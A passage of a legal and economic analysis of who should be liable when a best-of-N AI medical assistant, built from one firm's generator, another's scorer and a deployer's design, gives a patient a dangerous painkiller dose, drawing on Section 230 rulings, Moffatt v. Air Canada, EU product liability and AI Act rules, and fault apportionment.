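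The Third Circuit's TikTok decision is the best authority in US law for treating selection as a separate act with its own legal consequences. TikTok did not make the video, and the court did not need to treat it as though it had. But the decision only allowed the case to continue, and did not establish that TikTok was negligent or that its product was defective.

The majority also limited its reasoning to a feed of videos the user had not asked for. The judges wrote that if Nylah had found the video with TikTok's search function, TikTok might have looked more like a store of other people's content than a promoter of it, but they did not decide how to treat searches. The clinic's patient typed a question, so her case looks more like a search. However, a search engine retrieves existing pages, while D's system ordered 16 new answers.

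Judge Paul Matey, who agreed with part of the result, would protect TikTok for hosting the videos but not for distributing and recommending ones it knew could be harmful. Under his approach, the liability of S and D would depend on what they knew about dangerous answers, whereas under the majority's reasoning they would lose the Section 230 defense whether they knew or not.

### Ranking as ordinary publishing

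The Fourth Circuit reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). The plaintiff's father, the pastor Clementa Pinckney, was one of nine people Dylann Roof murdered at a church in Charleston in 2015. She alleged that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalize Roof by showing him racist material. The court held that Section 230 barred her claims about the algorithm. It reasoned that deciding how to arrange other people's posts is a publisher's job, even if software does the arranging. Nor did it matter that the aim was to hold attention, since newspaper editors also choose front-page stories to attract readers.

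This argument deserves to be taken seriously because a platform cannot show millions of posts at once. It has to order them somehow, and even newest-first favors people who post often. If ordering posts in any way exposed a platform to liability for the ones near the top, Section 230 would protect very little of what platforms do.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and much of the western United States, has taken this approach for years. Its opinion in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026) concerned violence against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. The plaintiffs alleged that Facebook boosted hateful posts because they drew more reactions, and that this attention encouraged people to write more such posts. The court illustrated the theory with a user who posts a recipe for fish curry and a conspiracy theory about the Rohingya. The conspiracy theory gets more comments,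 so Facebook shows it to more people, and the user learns to stop posting recipes.

The Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal. Under its precedents, matching users with posts is publishing. The judges also found that Meta had not made a "material contribution" to what was unlawful in the posts, because Facebook gave users blank boxes, did not ask for violent posts, and applied the same algorithm to anti-Rohingya posts as to everything else.

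All three judges nevertheless thought the circuit's case law had stretched Section 230 too far. Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, agreed with *Anderson* and urged the full court to reconsider its precedents. In her view, a company that studies its users and recommends things to them resembles a direct marketer or a matchmaker. Judge Ryan Nelson, who wrote the main opinion, argued separately for returning to the traditional meaning of "publisher". According to Daily Journal's *Section 230 is starting to show its cracks*, Nelson would still protect some algorithms that Berzon would not, but saw individually tailored algorithms as the clearest candidates for losing protection.

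The precedents still bind lower courts. In *Jane Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (November 2026), a non-precedential decision, the Ninth Circuit rejected a sex-trafficking victim's claim that Instagram's algorithms had encouraged connections between traffickers and vulnerable users. It also rejected her argument that *Moody* had overruled the earlier cases. But the judges let her pursue a claim that Meta had failed to provide an adequate way to report trafficking, because Meta could improve its reporting tool without necessarily monitoring what users post.

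A ruling in August 2026 made Section 230 less valuable to platforms without changing what it covers. A judge had refused to dismiss several claims against Meta about harm to young users, and Meta wanted to appeal before trial. The Ninth Circuit held, in an opinion reproduced by FindLaw, that Section 230 is a defense to liability, not an immunity from being sued, so Meta had to wait. The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* (2026) explains that the court left the question of the law's scope until after the trials. The digital rights group EFF objected that the full Ninth Circuit had decided in 2008 that Section 230 must also protect websites from long and expensive legal fights. The cost of a trial could matter almost as much as the verdict to a small company like S.

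### From a ranking to an injury

A plaintiff who gets past Section 230 still has to connect the ranking to the injury. In November 2026, New York's highest court considered that connection in lawsuits over the racist murder of ten Black people at a Buffalo supermarket in 2022. Survivors and relatives accused social media companies of building addictive platforms that helped radicalize the gunman, Payton Gendron.

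Peltz (2026) reports in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting* that the plaintiffs lost by four votes to three. In 2025 a lower appeals court had dismissed the case under both Section 230 and the First Amendment. The highest court upheld the dismissal for Discord, Twitch, Amazon and 4chan because the plaintiffs had not identified any addictive features of those services. For Meta, Google, YouTube and Reddit, the majority found Gendron's actions so extraordinary that they broke the chain of causation between the platforms' design and the deaths.

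Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, describes the split as effectively three to one to three. Judge Caitlin Halligan provided the fourth vote for the companies but agreed with the dissenters that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged a badly designed, addictive product. She was concerned that the design had allegedly harmed Gendron, who then planned the attack at length and killed other people. She also worried that basing liability on a mere correlation between social media use and later crimes could make it almost unlimited. The three dissenters would have let the case go forward, noting that Gendron described himself in his diary as an online "addict". A footnote in the majority opinion limits the ruling to cases like this one, where the product did not harm the plaintiffs directly.

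That footnote matters for the patient because she followed the answer and got hurt without a third person making a plan in between. Patients follow medical advice from a clinic, so a court would have trouble calling her decision extraordinary. If causation defeats her claim, the more likely reason is that another answer would have harmed her too.

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury accepted a more direct claim, finding Meta and YouTube liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The jury awarded $6 million and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. Meta then argued that Section 230 entitled it to win because she had been addicted to other people's content, not to the platform (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). The judge refused a new trial in June (Sunil, 2026,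 *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*), and the companies appealed in July (630 KHOW, 2026, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*).

The verdict suggests that jurors can understand a claim about how a product chooses and presents content. Its percentages are less helpful for the clinic case because Meta and YouTube ran separate products, each with its own feed. The jury did not have to divide responsibility for one choice between the company that wrote something and the company that ranked it.

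### The free-speech defense

*Moody* gives platforms a First Amendment defense that can conflict with Section 230. If a ranking is the company's own speech, the First Amendment may protect it, but under the Third Circuit's reasoning the company then loses its Section 230 defense. If the ranking merely passes on other people's posts, the company can use Section 230 more easily, but the constitutional argument is harder to make. Crowell's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* describes this trade-off and finds it difficult to apply to modern algorithms, which can be elaborate products in themselves.

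In *Moody*, the Supreme Court left open whether the First Amendment protects algorithms that respond solely to how users behave. Meta, Google and TikTok challenged a California law that stops platforms from using algorithmic feeds to deliver content to children without a parent's consent, and in August 2026 a federal judge again refused to block it. The judge told the companies that predictive algorithms which show "interesting" content are not protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. In June, a Massachusetts state judge had also pushed back when Meta compared Instagram's design to a newspaper's front page, according to Law360's *Meta's Newspaper Analogy Doesn't Sway Instagram Judge*.

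California is in the Ninth Circuit, so for now the same feed there can count as publishing under Section 230 but not as speech under the First Amendment. This is awkward, but the two questions arise under different laws, and courts can answer them differently.

S's scorer seems to fall on the less protected side, because it predicts which answer people will find helpful, and nobody at S decides what to tell a patient about painkillers. D might have a better argument if its selector applied written standards, such as preferring answers that cite an official drug label. But by making the selection look more like D's own expression, those standards would also make it harder for D to call the result somebody else's information. Even if the First Amendment applied, it would not necessarily defeat a claim about careless medical advice.

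### When a machine writes the candidates

D's system differs from a social network in several ways that weaken the comparison with publishing. People write posts for their own reasons, and the platform receives them whether or not it wants them. D's system requests its candidates, at D's expense, and discards nearly all of them.

A social network that fears liability for what it recommends may hide lawful posts by people who did nothing wrong. By contrast, nobody loses a chance to speak when D's filter rejects a harmless answer. The patient gets another answer, or perhaps waits for a pharmacist. Too much caution can still hurt patients who need help quickly, but that is a familiar problem in the design of medical products.

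The German court's reason for holding Google liable only after notice is also much weaker in D's case. Google's users created the defamatory pairings through their searches, whereas the patient only asked a question and a machine that D chose produced the dangerous answer. D can also predict many of the questions because its assistant serves one kind of business, while Google would have had to check suggestions for every name and subject that anyone might type.

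A feed shows many items, and users generally know that strangers wrote them. The clinic's assistant gives a single answer on the clinic's own website, which looks much more like a statement by the business. The patient also sees no alternatives that might make her doubt the answer.

S is in some ways easier to defend than TikTok, though. TikTok chose among an enormous number of videos and knew a good deal about each user, including her age. S's scorer compares 16 answers to one question and may have no information about the person who asked. If the patient did not mention her kidneys, the highest-ranked dose could have been right for most adults, and no scorer could have detected the danger from the text. D might then be at fault for not asking her about kidney disease before showing a dose.

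The motives also differ. The Rohingya plaintiffs alleged that Meta boosted toxic posts because those posts kept people on Facebook to see more ads. S trained its scorer to find helpful answers, which is what the patient wanted. But both systems can favor what people like at the time over what is good for them. If S knew that its raters could not recognize a dangerous dose, its better motive would be a weak defense to negligence.

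### Section 230 and another firm's model

None of the US rulings above concerned machine-written text. The Section 230 defense looks weak for companies like OpenAI that run both the generator and the selector, because the law protects a service only against claims over information from "another information content provider". A company that generates 16 answers with its own model and shows one has difficulty attributing that answer to another provider.

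D has more grounds for a defense because it bought its generator from G. The statute defines an information content provider as any person or entity "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". G is a company whose model generated the words, so D could argue that G provided the information and D only ranked it. The Ninth Circuit treats ranking as publishing.

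The phrase "in part" is a problem for D because two companies can both be responsible for creating the same text. D wrote the instructions that tell the generator to answer patients' questions, and it requested 16 answers to this one. In *Doe 1*, the Ninth Circuit emphasized that Facebook offered blank boxes and did not ask for violent posts, whereas D asked for medical answers. If D's instructions also told the generator to keep answers short, and the generator left out a warning about kidney disease as a result, D helped create what made the answer dangerous. A court could reasonably find a material contribution on those facts. The question would be closer if the instructions were vaguer.

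S has a better argument than D because S wrote no instructions and only assigned scores. Section 230 also extends to certain providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", which fairly describes a scorer. But the provider must still give multiple users access to a computer server or enable that access. A company that runs a gateway could probably meet that condition more easily than one that only publishes a file.

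If a court accepted that G's text was another company's information, the result could depend on where the patient sued. In the Ninth Circuit, S could argue that its scorer was neutral because it treated dangerous doses like any other text. In the Third Circuit, the patient could argue that the ranking was S's or D's own expression, although S and D would reply that she had asked a specific question. The neutrality argument would also be awkward for S in a negligence trial, where the patient would complain that the scorer could not tell a dangerous dose from a safe one.

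A practical objection to giving D this protection is that companies would have a reason to split one product between two firms. OpenAI could not use the protection for an answer from its own model, but D could use it for the same answer from a model it had bought. The patient might still sue G, which created the text, but D, which could have changed the selection that evening, would not be liable for it.

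Even if a court sided with D on Section 230, the patient might still have a narrower claim. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in the Instagram case, she could try to sue because the assistant had no workable way for people to report a dangerous answer. She would have a much better chance of proving that this failure hurt her if an earlier patient had received the same advice and tried to report it.

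## The case for holding the deployer responsible

The patient never dealt with G or S. D turned a general model and a general scorer into a source of medical advice by choosing the parts, how many candidates to generate, how strictly to filter them and what to use the system for. G and S could have sold the same parts to a company that writes advertising copy, and no patient would have been at risk.

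D could have protected her by setting N to 4, which would have cut the chance of a batch containing a dangerous answer from about 15% to about 4%, or by sending dose questions to a pharmacist. D is also best placed to see how the parts behave together. S's scorer may work well with a cautious generator but poorly with one that is sometimes confident and wrong, and S may not know which kind D has bought.

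In *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs*, Feng makes a similar argument from control, for German law on copyright and harm to reputation. Feng would not require companies that sell models to businesses, or release them openly, to filter outputs or look for particular violations. The provider of the finished system would have to act once somebody reported a violation, and to monitor outputs in advance where the risk was higher. In the clinic case, D can build a filter for one clinic's patients, while G would have to build one that suited all its customers.

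### An airline's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already flown. It also linked to a page on the same site that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, and the airline later refused him the discount.

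In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, held the airline liable for failing to take reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate, and awarded C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

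Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and Rivers decided the case without knowing. Moffatt did not have to find out who had built the chatbot or whether it had picked its answer from several candidates. That is a large practical advantage for a claimant, and the patient would want the same one against D. But the case carries little weight as a precedent. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to an academic mailing list, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. No supplier was a party, so Rivers never considered whether the airline could recover the money from somebody else.

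California bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, which rules out Air Canada's argument. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which began as Assembly Bill 316, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The law was mostly preventive, since no defendant is known to have used the defense successfully, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). The analysis gives Air Canada's attempt as its example.

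Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The enacted text explicitly lets defendants still offer evidence on causation, foreseeability, and the comparative fault of any other person or company. D could not argue in a California court that the assistant chose the answer by itself, but it could blame S's scorer. S could not use that argument either, because it developed an AI system. The law therefore gives the patient no particular reason to sue D before the others.

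### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, known as the Product Liability Directive, does put the maker of the finished product first in line for liability, and that liability is strict. Its definition of a product includes software. It covers products placed on the EU market or put into service after December 8, 2026. (The date was December 9 until the EU corrected it in May 2026.) If D launched the assistant earlier, the patient would have to rely on older law.

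The Directive covers only some kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner used it only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner did not use for work

The Directive covers the patient's injury and would cover the earnings she lost because of it, but it does not cover purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the Directive with JPMorgan Chase's warning in October 2026 that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any losses themselves. Those losses would fall outside the Directive, as would the cost of Moffatt's overpriced tickets. Feng points out that the Directive also excludes copyright and damage to reputation, so national law would govern a case in which a best-of-N system picked a defamatory answer.

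A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has somebody else design or make it, or presents themselves as its maker by putting their name on it. D is a manufacturer because it developed the assistant. The clinic could be one too if it put its name on the assistant and presented it as its own product.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use and the particular needs of the people the product is for, which in a clinic include people with weak kidneys. They must also consider whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" has failed to do so. D's safety filter fits that description well. But a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so the patient could not prove her case by pointing only to an improved scorer that S released the following year.

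Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product left their control. The Directive removes this defense for defects caused by software, software updates or missing safety updates that are still within the manufacturer's control. D runs the assistant on its own systems and can change the scorer at any time, so it could hardly argue that the defect arose after launch.

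D is also liable for defective components that it chose to build in. If a defective component from G or S made the assistant defective, that component's maker can be jointly liable with D for the whole loss. But a component maker, unlike D, can avoid liability by proving that the fault in the finished product came from that product's design or from the instructions the manufacturer gave it.

S's defense depends a lot on how it sold the scorer. Suppose S described it as a general tool for ranking helpful answers and said plainly that nobody had tested it on medical text. If D then used it to rank advice on doses, S could reasonably blame D's design. That defense would be much weaker if S had advertised the scorer to clinics, because a scorer sold for medical use that ranks a dangerous dose first is probably defective, whatever D did with it.

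G could use the same defense and argue that D drew 16 answers and let a popularity score choose among them. That argument would be stronger if the model gave dangerous advice once in a million draws than once in a hundred. At one in a hundred, a customer who drew only one answer each time would also hurt people before long.

D cannot reduce what it owes the patient on the ground that somebody else's act or omission contributed to the injury, and it cannot limit its liability to her by contract. D could also be the only party liable under the Directive, which exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the scorer came from unpaid volunteers, they would owe her nothing under these rules.

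### The American rule on components

US law protects component suppliers because a company that makes a standard part for hundreds of customers would otherwise have to study every machine those customers design. The American Law Institute, an organization of lawyers, judges and scholars that publishes influential summaries of US law, stated the rule in section 5 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. A supplier is liable if the component is defective and the defect causes the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participates in fitting the component into the product's design, the combination makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

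The Supreme Court of Tennessee adopted this rule in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001). Davis worked on a line of metal presses in a microwave oven factory in Memphis. Each press had a "light curtain", an infrared beam that shut the line down if anything crossed it. On the last press, the factory's layout put a robot inside the protected area, so the line could run only with that curtain switched off. When Davis reached in to clear scrap, a colleague restarted the line, and Davis lost three fingers and half his thumb.

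Komatsu made the presses, but another company, Orii, drew the layout to the factory owner's specifications. Davis's own expert criticized the line but had no complaint about the press as a separate product. A federal trial court ruled for Komatsu, and the appeals court then asked the Tennessee judges how state law treated components. The Tennessee judges found that every court to consider the rule had accepted it. Justia's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule* explains that California's standard jury instructions also follow section 5.

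The clinic's assistant could have a similar problem. Suppose G's model normally adds a warning to consult a pharmacist, and S's scorer gives answers with the warning lower scores because raters found them unhelpful. D then instructs the model to leave the warning out. G would be in roughly Komatsu's position, because G supplied a working safety feature and D designed a system that ran without it.

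A supplier could still be liable if it took part in integrating its component into the finished product. The official comments to section 5 give the example of a supplier that designs a component specifically to work in the finished product, or plays a substantial role in deciding which component suits it best. Building a part to the buyer's specifications is not enough, and neither is technical advice by itself. If S's engineers retrained the scorer for the clinic's assistant and helped D set the filter, S could be liable even though the scorer worked as designed. S probably would not be liable if its engineers only answered a few questions about installation.

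Here the American rule makes component makers liable in more cases than the European one. Under the Directive, a component maker that worked closely with D is still liable only if its component was defective, unless it did enough to count as a manufacturer of the assistant itself. In other respects the Directive is stricter on suppliers. Once the patient has established that the scorer was defective and made the assistant defective, S has to prove that D's design was to blame. An American claimant also faces the unsettled question of whether software is a product.

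Under both legal systems, the deployer is the natural first defendant for a fault in the combination. The AI LEAD Act would largely reverse that order in the United States by letting many deployers leave a case once the developer is a party and can pay.

### Provider and deployer under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses the word "deployer" for a different party. The Act's provider is the company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses that system in the course of its work. D is therefore the provider of the assistant, and the clinic is the deployer. G is the provider of a general-purpose model, which CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes as a building block that becomes part of a system once somebody adds other components, such as a user interface.

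The Act sets safety duties for regulators to enforce, and the strictest apply to providers of "high-risk" systems. A company can take on those duties without having built the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a distributor, importer, deployer or other company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. The same happens if it gives a system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. If the clinic bought a general office chatbot and started using it to diagnose patients, the clinic might become a provider.

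Changes to a model are harder to classify. D might train G's model further on a few thousand letters from doctors. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, not every such change makes a company the provider of a new model. But neither the guidelines nor the Act specifies who must ensure that a model complies after a change too small to make it a new one. G may not know about the change, and D may have no duty to document it. D would still be the provider of the finished assistant. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported that the EU's AI Office was still drafting guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain.

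The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties. For systems in listed areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, they now start on December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, they start on August 2, 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, cites delays in technical standards and in establishing national authorities. The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system was not postponed and has applied since August 2026, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026).

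Mills also notes that medical devices can count as high-risk if they need an outside safety assessment. If the clinic's assistant is such a device, D will be exposed to claims under the Product Liability Directive for almost 20 months before the AI Act requires it to manage risks and keep logs. Someone hurt in 2027 could therefore sue D even though the Act did not yet require D to keep the assistant's records.

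### How liability changes incentives

Liability determines who pays after someone is hurt, but it also affects how much care people take beforehand. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025), a University of Barcelona working paper, uses a mathematical model to compare holding an AI system's operator liable with holding its developer liable.

In the model, an operator such as a doctor or an engineer chooses between a safe option worth nothing and a risky one worth V. Circumstances are bad with probability q, in which case the risky option causes harm H to other people and the operator also loses d in reputation. The operator can buy a recommendation from an AI system. The recommendation is reliable and correct with probability p, the system's accuracy, and is otherwise no better than a coin toss. Before following a favorable recommendation, the operator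 can pay k for a check that exposes an unreliable recommendation with probability m. The operator cannot observe how much the developer chooses to spend on accuracy.

After a favorable recommendation, the probability that the circumstances really are good is:

β = (1 + p)(1 − q) / [(1 + p)(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

An operator who goes ahead without checking can expect:

V − (1 − β)(γH + d)

Here γ is 1 if the operator must pay for the harm and 0 if the developer must. When γ is 1, the operator bears every cost of the decision, so the choice that is best for the operator is also best for everyone together. Operator liability therefore gives the operator the right incentive to check.

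One of the paper's illustrations uses V = 4, H = 20, d = 4, q = 0.3, m = 0.8 and k = 0.2, with an accuracy of one half. A good recommendation is worth 4, a harmful one does 20 in damage, and the probability β that the recommendation is good is 0.875. Following the recommendation without checking it therefore has a total value of 1. Checking first reduces the chance of harm from 12.5% to 2.5% and raises the total value to about 1.87, even after subtracting the cost of the check and the value of good recommendations it wrongly rejects. An operator who must pay for the harm will therefore check. If the developer pays instead, the operator expects 3.5 without checking and only about 2.37 with it, and so skips the check even though checking has the higher total value.

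With these numbers, a liable operator ignores the AI when its accuracy is below about 14%, checks it between 14% and 89%, and trusts it above that. An operator who can pass the cost of any harm to the developer follows every favorable recommendation, however poor the system is.

Developer liability can also make operators too cautious. Suppose a mistake would badly damage a doctor's reputation, whoever compensates the patient. If the developer is liable, the doctor may foresee that checking the AI's advice won't seem worth the effort. Relying on unchecked advice would put the doctor's reputation at too much risk, so the doctor avoids the AI, even where using it and checking its advice would have helped.

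Operator liability has a weakness: it gives the developer no reason to improve accuracy. Buyers can't see extra accuracy, so they won't pay more for it, and the developer never pays for harm. De Chiara and colleagues find that operator liability can be better than developer liability only when it leads operators to make checks that are worth their cost. Once the basic technology is accurate enough to use unchecked, developer liability is better because it encourages further improvement. The economic case for holding the deployer responsible may therefore weaken as generators and scorers improve.

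The clinic's assistant only partly fits this theoretical result. The theoretical model has one developer and one operator, who looks at a single recommendation. D instead checks the assistant by testing it, installing a filter and deciding which questions need a pharmacist, and it has to do nearly all of this before the patient arrives. S's scorer is also a kind of check on G's model, but D bought it from another company and may know as little about its accuracy as about the generator's.

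### When a professional makes the final choice

Suppose D's system shows the three highest-ranked answers to a pharmacist, who sends one to the patient. D could then argue that a qualified person made the decision, but the pharmacist did not choose the scorer and cannot see the 13 answers it ranked lower.

Suppose a worker uses the system to answer 100 questions a day. It leads her toward a dangerous answer on one of them, and she catches four out of five of these. Over five days, only one of five dangerous answers gets sent, but if anybody investigates, they will investigate that one, which has her name on it. Her employer may conclude that she was careless, even though the deployer gave her a task in which a careful person misses one dangerous answer in five.

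De Chiara and colleagues consider a rule that could help her. An operator would be liable for failing to check, but one who checked could pass liability to the developer. This gives professionals a strong reason to check, sometimes even when checking is a waste of effort. It also requires proof that the check took place, and sometimes of what it found. D could record each review, but a record that she opened an answer does not show that she had time to think about it.

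In their model, a liable developer may invest less in accuracy when operators get better at spotting bad recommendations, because it expects them to catch more of its mistakes. D could reason the same way and keep a mediocre scorer because a pharmacist reviews everything.

Under the EU Directive, a mistake by the pharmacist would not reduce what D owed the patient if the assistant was also defective. In California, D could still present evidence of the pharmacist's share of the fault. That share should depend on what D's screen showed her. If it displayed the patient's kidney disease next to a dose that is dangerous for such patients, she had a fair chance to notice the danger. If D left the medical history off the screen, or expected her to approve an answer every ten seconds, the fault lies mostly in D's design.

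### When one company owns every part

For a system like GPT-5.5 Pro, a victim has an obvious defendant, but the company still has to work out who inside it should have prevented the harm. One team may train the generator, another the scorer, and a third may set N, the number of candidates per batch. Each team can do well by its own measure while the product gets more dangerous. If the first team halves the rate of dangerous answers from 1% to 0.5%, and the product team raises N from 16 to 64 to improve quality, the chance that a batch contains a dangerous answer rises from about 15% to about 27%. Unless the scorer or the filter is good at rejecting those answers, users may be worse off.

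The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which model makers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, deals with responsibility inside a company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that a company must define and assign:

- risk oversight
- risk ownership
- risk support and monitoring
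- risk assurance

The company has to describe the arrangement in its published or internal safety framework and give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

For a best-of-N product, the owner of the risk would need authority over the generator, the scorer and the number of candidates (N), and would have to answer for the harmful outputs that users see. People who do not report to that owner should check how the risk is managed, since owners have a reason to judge their own work generously.

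The code covers only systemic risks, meaning very large-scale dangers from the most capable models, so it does not address the wrong painkiller dose given to the clinic's patient. Assigning responsibility inside a company also does not determine who compensates a victim. But if the company has decided in advance who is responsible, three teams will find it harder to blame one another afterwards.

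### Deployers that cannot inspect what they buy

D may have ten employees, and it probably cannot examine G's training data or find out how S recruited its raters. G may also update the model without explaining what changed. De Chiara and colleagues consider this kind of secrecy realistic, because developers treat training data and model design as confidential. If D cannot tell a good scorer from a bad one, making D pay may do little to improve its choice. Making D pay also relieves G and S, who know the most, of the pressure to improve.

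D can still test the finished assistant without seeing inside any of its parts. If the assistant gives dangerous advice on 1% of dose questions, 300 independent test questions have about a 95% chance of revealing at least one dangerous answer. Even a small firm can afford this, though somebody with medical training has to read the answers. At a rate of 0.01%, D would need about 30,000 questions for the same chance. So a small deployer can reasonably be expected to find common faults, but it will miss rare ones that G or S might have found with far more data.

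D also chose what its assistant would be used for. A firm that can't afford to test medical advice can instead sell an assistant that books appointments and passes every medical question to the clinic's staff. Under the Directive, a manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time, but it is no defense that D's ten employees lacked the expertise to find it.

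Disclosure would answer more of the objection. In the economic model, if buyers can observe accuracy, operator liability gives the developer the right incentives too, because operators will pay more for a system that is less likely to cost them damages. G and S could publish test results for dose questions, and D could refuse to buy from a supplier that didn't. Separate results still wouldn't fully measure the patient's risk, which depends on how S's scorer ranks the answers that G's model writes. Somebody would have to test the two together, and D may be the only company that knows they are being used together.

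The case for holding D responsible depends on D being able to pay. De Chiara and colleagues assume that both sides can compensate victims in full, and acknowledge that the best rule would change if they could not. A company with €50,000 that faces a €1 million claim can lose only what it has, so it has much less reason to check than if it could pay in full. The Directive allows EU countries to set up compensation schemes for people whose liable company is insolvent, but does not require them to. Without such a scheme, the patient's compensation would depend on whether she also had a claim against G or S.

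## The case for holding them all responsible and dividing the cost

Even if D could pay for the injury alone, there are reasons to hold all three companies responsible. The patient got hurt because G's model wrote a dangerous answer, S's scorer ranked it first, and D combined the model and scorer without sending dose questions to a pharmacist. If any of these had gone differently, she would probably have read a safe answer.

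Putting the whole cost on one company can also make the others less careful. Suppose G's safety training, S's ranking and D's filter each stop nine dangerous answers in ten, and their failures are independent. One dangerous answer in a thousand then gets through all three. If the law makes only D pay, G and S may spend less on safety. If each of them then stops only half, 25 in a thousand get through, even though D is as careful as before.

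This argument applies only to companies that supplied a defective part or skipped a reasonable precaution. If G tested properly and sold a sound model, it should not have to pay a share.

### Many hands

The worry that responsibility gets lost among many contributors is older than language models. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a society that depends on computers. One was "many hands", meaning that when many people build a system, it may not be obvious who is to blame for what it does. The others were treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and the software industry claiming strong property rights while disclaiming liability.

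*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies the list to machine learning. It describes how a model passes from the people who define its task to those who train it, pick the best version and monitor it in use. Companies then build other companies' models into their products, and many people worked on each of those models too. A model's creator may share the blame for a bad use if they did not make clear what the model is for. Cooper and colleagues think engineers can trace harms through such a chain, though it is difficult. A company therefore can't excuse itself just by pointing out how many others were involved.

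They also discuss an imaginary system that detects tumors with 94% accuracy. Its developers could dismiss any missed tumor as one of the errors they had predicted. G could similarly reply that its model gives dangerous advice on 1% of draws, as documented, and that the patient was unlucky. But people at G decided that this error rate was low enough to sell the model.

Cooper and colleagues would allow many or even all contributors to be held accountable, and want audits at each stage of development instead of only at the end. They also support strict liability for whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. That proposal could leave a single defendant, so their work more clearly supports asking all three companies for an explanation than dividing the cost among them.

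Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, study systems that several companies produce together, with data flowing between them. They call the limit on how much of the chain a participant can see the "accountability horizon". One lesson of the paper, according to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, is that often no single organization can legitimately be held accountable. In the clinic case, G may see the requests that reach its model but not how S's scorer ranks the replies, and S may never learn that a clinic is using its scorer. This makes it unfair to blame either for everything, but it also limits how much care a court can expect from them, since G, for example, cannot correct a ranking it never sees.

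### One loss, three companies

Suppose the patient's loss comes to $100,000, she did nothing wrong, and a court puts 20% of the fault on G, 30% on S and 50% on D. (Arriving at such percentages is a hard problem in itself.)

Under proportionate liability, also called several liability, each company owes only its own share. The patient collects $20,000 from G, $30,000 from S and $50,000 from D. Under joint and several liability, she can demand the full $100,000 from any one of them. If D pays, it can claim $20,000 from G and $30,000 from S, which lawyers call recourse or contribution. If all three companies can pay, each ends up paying the same amount under either rule, but under the second rule D, rather than the patient, has to collect from G and S.

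If S is insolvent, the choice of rule decides who loses S's $30,000:

| Rule when S cannot pay | G pays | D pays | Patient goes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate liability | $20,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| Joint and several liability, with D absorbing S's share | $20,000 | $80,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several liability, with G and D splitting S's share by fault | $28,571 | $71,429 | $0 |

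The split in the last row is common in American law, according to Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), who studied how people divide fault for harm involving AI. They cite a 1983 California case, *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, in which one party was insolvent. The court treated the case as if that party had never taken part, rather than dividing its share equally, so the remaining shares of 10% and 40% became 20% and 80%.

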